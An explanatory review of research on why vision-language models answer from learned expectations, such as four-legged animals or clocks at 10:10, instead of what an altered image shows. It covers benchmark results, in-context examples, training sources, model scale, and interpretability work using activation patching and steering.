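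Five leading models of 2025 were also shown each altered animal next to its original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. A model that noticed any difference could have answered without counting, but the models correctly said "no" only 11.76% of the time. This is only weak evidence that they missed the alteration, because models tend to say "yes" regardless, and a model that recalled "four" for both animals would also say "yes".

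### Asking about the picture in stages

A model that sees the evidence but disregards it should be able to answer simpler questions about the same picture. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with captions that are missing a word. In one, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", the text alone suggests "volleyball". In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

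Before looking at the completed caption, the researchers check whether the model recognises that soccer is being played, whether it knows who is playing what, and whether it rejects the false combinations, such as women playing volleyball. After seeing the picture, the model kept its wrong guess for some captions and corrected it for others. The table compares these two groups, with ranges covering four small open models.

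| Question | Kept the wrong guess | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 64–93% right | 78–99% right |
| Are the women playing soccer? | 74–89% right | 89–98% right |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 16–30% right | 53–61% right |

High scores on the first two kinds of question are weak evidence that the models that kept "volleyball" saw the women's soccer game, or anything at all. The right answer to those questions is always "yes", and to the third kind always "no". A model that said "yes" to everything would therefore score 100%, 100% and 0%, which is not far from the middle column.

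The cases in which a model answered all the questions correctly, including those that call for a "no", are more informative. In these cases, the model completed the caption correctly about 90% to 98% of the time. It rarely answered from expectation once its answers showed that it had identified the scene correctly, though such scenes may also have been the clearest ones.

Fang and colleagues then looked separately at captions that created a very strong expectation, where the text-only guess was at least 99 times as probable as the right word. All five models they tested were less accurate on these captions, by 2 to 8 points. The numbers are small, though, and the largest drop comes from ten mistakes in 99 of these captions against one in 43 of the others. They also reworded some captions slightly, for example from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This weakened the expectation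 and could change the final word, while the answers to the staged questions stayed right. They selected these examples to show that such overriding happens, so we can't use them to estimate how often.

### What worked examples bring out

The most direct test is to weaken the expectation and see whether the model then answers correctly. Wang and colleagues did this with in-context demonstrations, which are examples in the prompt that each contain a picture, a question and the right answer. The examples don't change the model's weights, so if a few of them correct an error, the model probably already had the necessary ability.

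Wang and colleagues tested the five features described earlier on 650 ordinary and 510 altered pictures, with up to 32 examples in each prompt. A model shown mostly five-legged animals could learn to answer "five" without using the picture, so they balanced the examples so that one, two, three, four and five legs appeared about equally often, and mixed ordinary with altered pictures. They never used the test picture as an example, and they averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

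With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, the models should have improved similarly on both kinds of picture. The table breaks down these changes and adds the change on plain drawings of shapes.

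| Feature | Altered, 8B | Altered, 32B | Altered, 235B | Ordinary, 235B | Plain shapes, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −6.3 | +1.8 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 | 0 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +3.0 | +21.5 |
| Position | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 | +11.9 |

(The paper's numbers don't fully agree with one another. Weighted by the number of pictures, the gains for the 235B model average about 23 points, not 27.2, and elsewhere the paper puts the 32B model's gain on colour at 26.7 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.)

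The last column shows which gains relate to expectation. The examples improved the 32B model's answers about direction as much for plain shapes, which have no usual direction, as for altered pictures, so they may only have clarified what "front" and "up" mean in this task. The same is true of position. For legs, colour and shape, the model could already do the task on plain drawings, so the examples must have helped with something specific to familiar subjects.

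Further controls on leg counting support this. When Qwen3-VL-32B always gave its most probable answer, 16 examples raised its accuracy across all animals from 32.1% to 54.4%. With blank images in place of the example pictures, accuracy was 28.4%, so a longer prompt with varied answers was not enough to improve it. Examples of counting plain shapes raised accuracy to 43.5%, about half the gain from the original examples. The shapes could show the model that it should count, but not that the animals might have unusual numbers of legs.

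Wang and colleagues also blocked the model from using the image tokens that seemed to represent the kind of animal, such as "peacock". Accuracy on legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. Blocking tokens adds no information about legs, so the remaining tokens must have contained enough to correct some of the mistakes.

None of this shows that the model perceived the legs clearly, because worked examples can correct an answer even when perception is quite poor. Suppose the model's prior makes four legs 1,000 times as probable as five, and the image favours five by only 20 to 1. By Bayes' rule, four is still 50 times as probable as five. If the examples change the prior so that four and five legs are equally probable, the same weak evidence makes five 20 times as probable as four.

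Small models benefited much less from examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models use examples more to learn the format than to override an expectation. Shuffling the answers in 32 examples of plain shapes lowered the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B model's only from 63.7% to 63.4%. The 2B model seems to have made little use of the examples' content, so a small model's failure to improve doesn't prove that it can't see the alteration.

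### Why did VLMBias find that examples don't help?

Vo and colleagues had tried worked examples earlier and reported in their main text that these do not help, but the results in their appendix are mixed. They gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one picture of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, each with a correct label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, about as much as worked examples helped Qwen3-VL-32B on altered pictures overall. The accuracy of o4-mini rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%.

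| | Vo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 2 | Up to 32 |
| Leg counts in the examples | Four and five | One to five, balanced |
| Models | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Open models from five families |
| Reasoning | On for o4-mini | Off in the main runs |

Wang and colleagues blame the small number of examples and the lack of variety in the examples' answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. More examples might not help o4-mini, because its reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were correct, even when the prompt described them as verified. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since turning it on made no consistent difference to how Qwen3-VL and the larger Gemma-4 model used examples. Giving o4-mini 16 balanced examples would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

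In their last and most revealing variant, Vo and colleagues added a hint that the animal in the test picture had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number dropped from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of its answers were right. The other 79% or so were different wrong numbers. Even when o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, it still couldn't count the legs.

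GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% with the same hint, but this doesn't prove that it could see the alterations. Of the 91 altered animals, 68 had five legs, and one of the examples showed a five-legged animal. A model that followed the hint and answered "five" every time, without looking at the images, would have scored 75%. Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence because balanced examples avoid this problem.

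### Failures without an expectation

*Vision language models are blind* tested models on simple drawings, and they averaged 58% in 2024. Those drawings are now partly outdated as a test of plain perception. Vo and colleagues note that OpenAI later reported 90% for o3 and o4-mini when the models could use tools such as cropping and zooming. Enlarging part of a picture gives the encoder a better view of it but adds no information about what to expect, so the improvement suggests that the encoder had missed some details the first time.

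Newer models still fail on harder drawings, such as the tangled loops in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount around small numbers, but they acknowledge that some models miscount even a few objects, citing the 2026 paper *Counting to four is still a chore for VLMs*. Worked examples don't reliably fix counting errors either. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, providing 16 examples improved counting for some numbers but worsened it for others, such as 10 and 15.

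Models also seem to rely more on expectation when details are harder to make out, as Bayes' rule would predict. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered bugs, whose parts are often thin and numerous, but for only 9% of the altered buildings. In VLMBias, models counted the altered parts of shoe logos correctly 17.57% of the time, against 0.44% for the much smaller logos on cars. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the subjects differ in other ways too.

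### How much does each explanation cover?

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for two models. On the altered animals, 16 examples raised accuracy from 21.3% to 70.1% for Gemma-4-31B and from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The examples thus corrected about 62% of Gemma's mistakes and 33% of Qwen's. Some of the new right answers may be luck, because a model that has learned to expect anything from one to five legs can guess at random and be right a fifth of the time. The usual multiple-choice correction for guessing lowers the shares to about 52% and 16%.

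By this estimate, Gemma-4-31B had usable evidence for roughly half or more of the altered animals it got wrong, but answered from expectation anyway. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the share was at most a third. Both shares could be too low, because 16 examples may not remove an expectation completely. For colour, the examples corrected between half and nine tenths of Qwen3-VL-32B's mistakes, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The explanation that models see the alteration and disregard it therefore fits errors about colour better than errors about legs.

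The encoder may not be the cause of the remaining mistakes. The probe of LLaVA-OneVision-S detected the fifth leg in the encoder's output, and the same model struggled with rectangles that its last layer separated perfectly. If larger models are similar, many of the remaining mistakes happen because the language model can't use the information about the leg that the encoder kept. Nobody has published a leg-counting probe of Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3-VL-32B. Running one on the animals whose legs they still miscount after 16 examples would show how often the encoder lost the leg.

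## Where do the expectations come from?

A vision-language model could learn that dogs have four legs at any stage of its training, from text, captioned pictures or questions about pictures. Researchers have mostly studied the stages separately, so we know more about what a model can learn from each than about how much each contributes to the model's expectations.

### Text

Language models learn a lot about the visible world before they receive any images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 16 kinds of text, including web pages, literature, code and writing about food. They then gave the models an image encoder, trained them on a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million instructions, and scored them on 16 sets of visual questions. Only the text differed in the main comparisons,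 so it should account for the differences in scores.

Text that describes visible things helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text, such as code and mathematics, kept raising the scores until it made up about 75% of the total. The best of 30 mixtures had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. It averaged 32.7% on the visual questions, compared with 30.7% for the worst.

In a larger test, Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The one trained on more reasoning text and less visual text scored 38.64%, and the other scored 37.32%. The difference is small and comes from a single random seed, so it may be due to chance.

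Han and colleagues also use the word "prior" differently, to mean any knowledge or skill from text that later helps with images, and they did not test altered pictures. We therefore can't tell from their results how much text a model needs before it expects a dog to have four legs. But if a small share of descriptive text is enough for general visual knowledge, a model probably needs very little text to learn a fact this common.

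Models seem to learn to examine images later. When Han and colleagues removed the training questions about perception, scores fell most on general perception and on reading text and charts. Scores on reasoning tasks depended more on the earlier text. So a model may learn what dogs are like before it has any practice examining pictures of them. This order applies only to models that receive images after text. If a developer mixes the two from the start, it is hard to tell whether the model learned a given fact from text or from images.

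### Photographs and captions

Captioned pictures probably strengthen these expectations. Captions rarely mention how many legs a dog has, and because people mostly photograph typical things, hardly any picture shows a dog with an unusual number of legs.

Dogs are a poor test of whether a model's expectations come from text or photographs, because both suggest that dogs have four legs. Clocks are a better test. Advertisers have set watches to about ten past ten for decades, whereas text mentions every time of day, so an expectation that clocks show 10:10 is more likely to come from photographs.

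Some models have a strong expectation that clocks will show 10:10. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B included "10:10" in its answers for 72.88% of real clocks and 50.74% of computer-generated ones. GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of the real clocks, and InternVL3.5-38B for about 12%. The researchers had avoided real clocks that showed 10:10, and they chose the times on the generated clocks at random. If every minute was equally likely, 10:10 was right for about one generated clock in 720.

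The paper suggests that advertisements and product listings are the likely cause. That fits the higher rate on real clocks, although these may also have been harder to read. This explanation does not show how the model learned to state the time in words, since a caption for a watch is more likely to give the brand than the time. The model might have learned it from questions about clocks, or from articles that explain the advertisers' habit.

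### Image generators draw the usual thing too

Image generators show similar expectations. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi badge with five rings, it often drew four. But the same model also answers questions about images, so it isn't an independent case.

Training on questions can't be the only source of such expectations, because image generators, which learn to produce pictures rather than answer questions, show them too. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 33.7% of the clocks drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48.0% of those drawn by Flux.2 showed 10:10, even though the prompts asked for various times.

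Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed about 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current generators, in three different ways, for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| How the prompt gave the times | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
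| In digits | 34% | 21% |
| As a description of the hands | 30% | 18% |
| As the same description with a drawn diagram | 75% | 2% |

(Two of the 20 generators could not accept a diagram.)

Most of the generators could therefore draw other times, but they often still drew the usual 10:10 when a written prompt asked for something else. The diagram also gave the generator angles to copy, so it did more than weaken the expectation. Not every failure came from expectation. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet none of its nine pictures was fully right when the prompt gave the times in digits.

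Other AI models read the clocks in these pictures, and such models tend to answer "10:10" themselves. Cazzaniga reduced the risk of this error by having them report where each hand pointed instead of the time. The models also found very few clocks at 10:10 in the pictures made with a diagram, so they were not reporting 10:10 for everything.

Cazzaniga presumes that the generators picked up the habit from photographs, but the experiment doesn't identify its origin.

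### Rewarding right answers

The last stage of training may teach a model to answer from expectation even when it has an image. Asadi and colleagues propose this hypothesis to explain why models describe images that nobody supplied. During this stage, a model receives an image and a question and has to produce the right answer. A model that already knows a lot from text can often do this without the image, so it might learn to ignore the image. Asadi and colleagues call for controlled training experiments to test the idea.

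The usual scoring rule shows why the incentive to look could be so weak. For each answer, training gives the model a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability that the model gave to the right answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 dogs in the training questions have four legs and one has three. A model that recognises a dog and gives "four" a probability of 99.9% and "three" 0.1%, without counting, has an average penalty of:

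0.999 × (−ln 0.999) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.008

Counting the dogs' legs perfectly would reduce the average penalty from 0.008 per question to zero. Suppose instead that the question is how many screws are in a bin, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Guessing then has an average penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, so learning to count the screws could reduce the penalty by nearly 300 times as much as learning to count the dogs' legs.

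Counting legs could even increase the penalty. If one leg is hidden behind another, a person writing the training answers would probably still put "four", but a model that counted the visible legs would answer "three".

This would explain why a model that can count well in general might still not count the legs of a familiar animal. The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not that it causes the errors.

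An experiment by Han and colleagues offers some indirect support. Before the normal training on questions about images, they trained the models on the same kind of questions without the images. This raised the average scores of their two large models by about 0.9 points. Scores on questions that need knowledge rose by about two points, while scores on reading text and charts fell by 0.7 to 1.0. So training on questions can improve a model's results by teaching it to answer from text.

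But Han and colleagues point out that the extra stage may also have helped by teaching the model the format of the questions. They advise against making the stage standard practice, because a model should notice when an image is missing. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on questions about the same familiar things, one with only ordinary pictures and the other with many unusual ones. The two copies could then be compared on altered pictures of things that neither had seen in training.

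### Does a word or a picture set off the expectation?

What triggers an expectation is a separate question from where the model learned it. Two experiments on what triggers expectations seem to have conflicting results. In the first, already described, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal" in CounterCount's questions, which hardly changed the results.

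Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", in a strip above each VLMBias picture and left the picture itself unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the name printed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.67 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.81 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.98 points |
| o3 | −6.41 points |
| o4-mini | −6.56 points |

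The name therefore reduced the models' few right answers by about a quarter. Vo and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when they put the name in the question, a setup closer to the one Alzahrani and colleagues tested.

Reasoning might explain part of the disagreement. The three models with the largest drops reason before they answer, while Alzahrani and colleagues had switched reasoning off. A model that reasons has more opportunity to recall facts about the subject named. A name also adds no information if the model already recognises the subject, such as a parrot, so the names may have been more useful in VLMBias, where some subjects, such as the logos on cars, are small.

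A printed name can also mislead by itself. The words "Ebbinghaus illusion" above two circles that actually differ in size suggest that the picture is the standard illusion. Vo and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral word in the same place, so some of the drop may come from having any text there.

Together, the results suggest that a name can strengthen an expectation that the picture has already set off. They don't establish where the expectation came from, though both teams draw conclusions about this. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the knowledge can't come from language alone, because removing the name made no difference. However, a model could recognise a parrot in the picture and then recall something it had learned from text. Vo and colleagues take the effect of the printed name as confirmation that the bias comes from text, but a word could also bring back something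 the model had learned from pictures.

### Do larger models rely more on expectation?

Larger models know more, which could give them stronger expectations, but they may also be better at using the image. In VLMBias, larger models did worse in both open families that Vo and colleagues compared, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. Their bias rates were about 1.26 times as high as those of the smaller models. But in CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual number less often in every open family except Gemma-3.

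The age of the models can't fully explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL improved with size on a third test. The table shows its results on the rare scenes that Ma and colleagues collected, counting only the questions it got wrong without the image. We calculated the last column by dividing the number of repeated answers by the total number of wrong answers.

| Parameters | Right with the image | Repeated the wrong answer | Share of mistakes that were repeats |
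|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 28.8% | 63.2% | 89% |
| 7 billion | 34.5% | 55.4% | 85% |
| 32 billion | 48.9% | 42.8% | 84% |
| 72 billion | 54.9% | 37.0% | 82% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reliance on expectation does not decrease with scale. Their overall figures don't support this, since in all six open families the largest model repeated the answer it gave without the image less often than the smallest did. They report exceptions for some kinds of knowledge. The larger models in this family made far fewer mistakes, but most of those mistakes were still repeats of the answer given without the image, and the last column shows that this share changed little with size.

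The same test suggests that larger models have stronger expectations. Ma and colleagues chose questions whose right answer differs from the one people would expect, so a model with strong expectations should rarely be right without the image. Random guessing would get about 1,125 of the 4,500 questions right. Without the image, the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model got 236 right and the largest got 119.

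If larger models have both stronger expectations and better perception, Bayes' rule could reconcile the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a larger model's prior odds in favour of the usual answer are ten times those of a smaller one. If the alteration is easy to see, the larger model might get evidence 100 times as strong as the smaller model does, so its final odds would be shifted tenfold towards the right answer compared with the smaller model's. If the alteration is hard to make out, the larger model's evidence might be only twice as strong, and its odds would be shifted fivefold towards the usual answer.

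The two counting tests fit this pattern. VLMBias includes small logos and boards with many lines, while CounterCount mostly uses small numbers and often makes larger changes. Smaller models may also have lower bias rates in VLMBias because they miscount more randomly. Most of its alterations change a number by one, so a random miscount is sometimes right. Neither explanation accounts for why larger Gemma-3 models were less accurate on CounterCount, when larger models in other families were more accurate on the same pictures.

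The commercial models don't help settle the question. They scored below the best open models on CounterCount, and Alzahrani and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone is not enough. But they could only presume that the commercial models are larger, and the commercial and open models also differ in their training.

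## What happens inside the network when image and expectation disagree?

When a model's weights are free to download, researchers can record and change its internal states as it answers a question. They have mostly done this with colour. Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue strawberry. The right answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", and the right answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red". The picture and the weights are the same both times, so the network must use the wording of the question to choose between the two colours.

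### How "blue" and "red" compete

Every token has a vector, and each layer of the language model adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The answer comes from the last token of the prompt, whose vector after the final layer is:

final vector = starting vector + what the attention heads added + what the MLPs added

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the last token, one head might bring in the colour from the image tokens that cover the strawberry, and another might bring in the word "usually" from the question. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Studies of text-only models suggest that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge.

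The model uses the final vector to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The gap between two logits determines the odds between two answers. If the logit of "blue" is 4 higher than that of "red", "blue" is about 55 times (e⁴) as probable.

Researchers can apply the same conversion to the last token's vector at an earlier layer to see which answer is ahead there, a method called the logit lens. But later layers may not use that answer, so researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what affects the final answer.

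### Activation patching

The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Lietzow and colleagues ran each model on the recoloured strawberry with the "usually" question and saved its states. They then ran it on the same picture with the "this strawberry here" question, but replaced one state with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves towards "red", the saved state carries something that favours "red". They also patched in the opposite direction.

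To measure how far the answer moves, they use a restoration score. Let *D* be the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". The source run supplies the saved state, and the target run receives it:

restoration score = (*D* after patching − *D* in the target run) ÷ (*D* in the source run − *D* in the target run)

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully reproduced the source run's preference. Here is an example with invented logits:

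| Run | "red" | "blue" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ("usually") | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Target ("this strawberry here") | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Target with one state patched | 13 | 14 | −1 |

The score is (−1 + 4) ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.5, so this one state accounts for half of the difference between the runs. But the model would still answer "blue" because *D* is below zero, so Lietzow and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of examples in which the answer changes.

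### The heads behind "red"

Lietzow and colleagues studied five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. These models often answer "blue" even to the "usually" question, so for each model the analysis covers only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467.

They first patched the last token's whole vector, one layer at a time. In each model, at least 80% of the rise in the restoration score came from a window of 7 to 16 consecutive layers. This window began 52% to 76% of the way through the network, so the choice between "red" and "blue" forms mostly in the second half.

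Lietzow and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time. Most heads had almost no effect, and only 2.5% to 4.8% had a noticeably larger one. Some of those worked against the patched answer. By our count from the paper's lists, the heads that supported it make up 1.6% to 3.8% of each model's heads. To test whether the model needs the supporting heads, the researchers set their outputs at the last token to zero.

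| Model | Supporting heads | "Usually" answers flipped | "This one here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly gave the picture's colour whichever question they were asked. Removing MLPs had a similar but weaker effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that following the image is the default, and that answering from knowledge depends on a few heads that override it. This override is spread across more heads in some models than in others. One head in PaliGemma 3B flipped 58.7% of the "usually" answers by itself, while no single head in Qwen-VL 7B flipped more than 9.4%.

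The heads seem to play two different roles. Writing heads, which sit in late layers, add the answer to the residual stream. Lietzow and colleagues converted the change in each head's output between the two questions into vocabulary scores. For writing heads, the picture's colour was among the top 20 tokens in over 80% of examples. For most of the other important heads, it almost never was. These routing heads influence what information reaches the answer but don't add a colour themselves. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they attend more to the text when the question contains "usually" and more to the image when it contains "this". In PaliGemma, they attend mostly to the image for both questions but take different information from it.

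A second set of pictures gave similar results. These pictures show oddities such as a snowplow clearing sand, for which the two answers are "snow" and "sand". Removing the supporting heads flipped 38% to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of those about the picture. Only 17 to 33 pictures per model were usable, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

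It is less clear that vision takes priority over memory in these models. The main experiment kept the picture the same and changed the question, so the heads it identified may be ones that respond to the word "usually". A model without them might answer every question as if it were about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a check that kept the question the same and changed the picture. Removing the heads found this way flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. They note that even the highest figure is well below 68%. But in three of the five models, removing these heads flipped more answers about the picture than about what is usual (40.6% against 1.4% in Qwen-VL 3B), so answers about the picture can also depend on particular heads.

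The "usually" answers may also have been easier to flip because they were less secure to begin with. Qwen-VL 3B rarely gets these questions right when the picture is recoloured, and when it does, "red" may often have scored only slightly higher than the alternative. Removing heads doesn't always have a large effect, since removing those that worked against the patched answer flipped at most 19.2% of "usually" answers, but those groups of heads were also smaller.

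### Why does expectation win when models count legs?

If vision is the default, it is puzzling that the models tested on VLMBias almost always gave the usual number of legs. This is partly because the two studies asked different questions. Lietzow and colleagues asked about strawberries in general, so "red" was correct, whereas VLMBias asked about the picture, so "four" was wrong. Lietzow and colleagues also left out every picture for which a model gave the usual colour when asked about the object shown. The heads they found help a model recall a fact when asked for it, but may not be involved when a model is asked about a picture and recalls a fact instead.

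Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the errors that Lietzow and colleagues left out. They asked ten open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, about 493 recoloured objects, using questions such as "What color is the strawberry?" At the final layer, the colour in the picture had a higher logit than the object's usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

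In the remaining cases, the models seem to have registered the colour but failed to use it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's internal states for the recoloured object with its states for the ordinary one. The difference was about as large when the model favoured the usual colour as when it favoured the colour in the image, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. In the seven smaller models, linear probes could also detect the colour after only a tenth of the layers, with nearly the same confidence in both cases.

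The patching experiment in the same paper is less convincing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and replaced the model's internal states at one layer with those from a run on the object in its usual colour. Replacing the states of all tokens changed 60% to 84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens' states changed almost as many answers in most models, while replacing only the text tokens' states changed at most 2%, and replacing only the last token's states changed at most 1%.

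The switch to "red" shows that the colour is still stored in the image tokens at that depth, where later layers can retrieve it. It does not show expectation overriding the image, because the new states come from a picture of a red strawberry, and a model that always reported what it saw would also switch to "red". States from a picture of a green strawberry would be a better test. If the answer became "green", the model would be following the new image, and if it became "red", expectation would have taken over.

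Model size doesn't explain why models give the usual number of legs instead of the number in the picture. With colour, larger models favoured the picture over expectation more often than smaller ones did. The share of cases in which they did so rose from 58% to 87% between the 8- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Yet large commercial models still gave the usual number of legs.

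The feature itself probably matters more. The probes showed that colour is available early. A leg count combines several parts of the picture, so it may not be ready when the model forms its answer, and the model could then say "four" because no other answer has strong support. This is a guess, since none of these patching studies looked at a model counting legs.

These studies also covered only open models released in 2025 or earlier. Lietzow and colleagues tested models with up to 10 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion but did not look for individual heads. Outside researchers can't patch commercial models such as GPT-5 because they can't access the internal states.

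### Steering the answer

Researchers can also add a fixed vector that pushes the answer one way, instead of copying a state from another run. To build such steering vectors, Golovanevsky and colleagues showed a model each picture of their recoloured objects twice, asking, for example, "What color is this strawberry?" and then "What color are most strawberries?" They subtracted the last token's state in the second run from its state in the first, and averaged the differences over all the pictures. Adding this average pushes the answer towards the image, and subtracting it pushes towards the prior answer.

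They added the vector to the last token's state in several middle-to-late layers, using only inputs that the model had got wrong. The table gives the share of answers that changed as intended.

| Model | Colour, towards the image | Colour, towards the prior | Size, towards the image | Size, towards the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
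| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

Pushing towards the image worked better in every case, which fits the idea that vision is the default. But these tests used only inputs that the model had got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the same push would make wrong.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did measure that, using a similar vector. They subtracted the average state for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones, then tested the resulting vector on 293 other recoloured pictures. At the best of five layers, it corrected 11 of Qwen2-VL's roughly 34 mistakes and made one right answer wrong. In InternVL2, it corrected 16 of about 48 mistakes and made six right answers wrong. These gains are far below 90%, although the vectors and the selection of pictures also differed.

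Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, changed the attention of individual heads instead. They gave two models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma-3 12B, unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the", with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Adding the picture lowered the probability LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised that of "sun" to 26%. The usual word remained more probable than the pictured one for 27% of 436 such pictures.

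Using the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured one. The second group directed about 60% of its attention to image tokens, compared with 22% for the average head. They then increased the first group's attention to the text and reduced the second group's attention to the image. The usual word scored higher than the pictured one in 74% of cases, up from 27% without the changes. The opposite changes lowered the share to 16%. The same changes to 100 randomly chosen heads made little difference.

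Here, pushing the model towards the prior answer was easier than pushing it towards the image, the reverse of what Golovanevsky and colleagues found. The method may explain the difference. Reducing attention to the image leaves the model with less evidence for "sun", and the sentence already suggests "moon".

Ortu and colleagues also checked whether the 20 image-favouring heads handle vision in general. Reducing their attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE's questions about which objects are present, whereas removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. They conclude that the model uses these heads specifically when knowledge and image conflict. But the POPE result shows only that recognising objects doesn't depend on these heads. A test with ordinary questions about colour, position and number would be more informative.

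### Which answer comes first?

The studies seem to disagree about whether knowledge or vision comes first. Using the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues saw "red" rise in the middle to late layers before "blue" overtook it near the end, and concluded that models start from stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues found the opposite order. States patched in from the question about this strawberry could flip half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than states from the "usually" question.

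The choice of examples may account for much of this. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models what colour most strawberries are, the models usually answered "blue". Lietzow and colleagues kept only examples in which the model answered the "usually" question with "red". The last change of lead, if there is one, must be to the final answer, so selecting examples by their final answer influences which colour seems to arrive late. The lead changed for only 58% of recoloured objects in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, so there may be no general order.

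### Visual detail that fades in late layers

Image tokens also seem to lose some detail in the second half of the network, where Lietzow and colleagues located the decision. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested how well the image tokens' value vectors alone could support tasks such as outlining an object or finding the same point in two pictures. A token's value vector contains what an attention head copies when it attends to that token.

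In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, performance on outlining improved up to layers 14 and 15 of 28 and then fell steeply. Performance on matching points improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily. At their best, the value vectors did better on all six tasks than the image tokens entering the language model, so the early layers had added something useful. The researchers suggest that later layers lose visual detail because they mainly serve to produce text. They also estimate that for a third of the art-style questions in one benchmark, the model held the necessary visual information but did not use it in its answer.

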